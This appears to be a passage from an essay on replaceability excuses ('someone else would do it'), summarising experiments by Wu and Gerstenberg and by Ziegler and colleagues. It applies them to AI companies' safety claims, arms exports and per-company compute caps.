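People also judge others by how replaceable they are. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) propose that observers imagine removing a person and consider how likely the outcome would have been to change. In their experiments, a village needs a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor to build a ship. One person from each trade does the work, and participants judge how responsible each is for the result.

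Suppose three other carpenters and one other tailor live in the village, and each is free half the time. The chance that nobody could have replaced the carpenter is 0.5³, or 12.5%, while for the tailor it is 50%. So the model predicts that people will give the tailor more of the credit, though both were equally necessary. Three experiments varied how many replacements there were, how likely they were to be free, and how likely it was that one would be needed. Across these experiments, the model predicted people's judgments better than models based only on what actually happened.

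The ship always gets built in these experiments, so they test how people assign credit. People may not reduce blame in the same way when someone is replaceable, particularly if they agree with Swenson that a wrongdoer is just as much to blame when someone else was ready to do the same thing. But Wu and Gerstenberg cite research in which people held the person who made a decision more responsible than the person who carried it out, possibly because the second person is easier to replace. If that is the reason, the excuse should work better for an engineer at an AI company than for its chief executive.

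If observers treat credit and blame alike, people have a motive to describe themselves as hard to replace when things go well and easy to replace when they go badly. An AI company does both when it says that its safety research would be lost without it but that a rival would build the same dangerous models.

### From twenty cents to a company

The participants in these experiments were mostly students or members of survey panels, making anonymous decisions about a few euros. An executive has far more to gain, which should make the excuse more attractive, but also faces employees, journalists and courts that may not accept it. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger. Companies and governments can also negotiate with their rivals, which the Amsterdam traders could not do.

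Exaggeration is probably a bigger problem outside the laboratory. The traders knew the rules, saw others trading within seconds and earned a bonus for guessing correctly. A government that sells weapons often never finds out whether another government would have sold them instead, and it faces no direct penalty for overestimating how likely that was. Ziegler and colleagues mention that Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016 both defended British arms exports by saying that others would supply the weapons. These experiments can't show whether either man believed this or whether it was true.

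Selection had little effect in the Amsterdam markets, but it may matter more in companies, where worried researchers can resign and managers can promote people who find the excuse convincing.

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that rules can create or remove the excuse. Ziegler and colleagues recommend limiting how much each person can trade, because under a shared quota one trader's restraint leaves more for the rest. For AI, that would favour a cap on each company's computing power over a single industry-wide allowance, which would let rivals use whatever a cautious company left.
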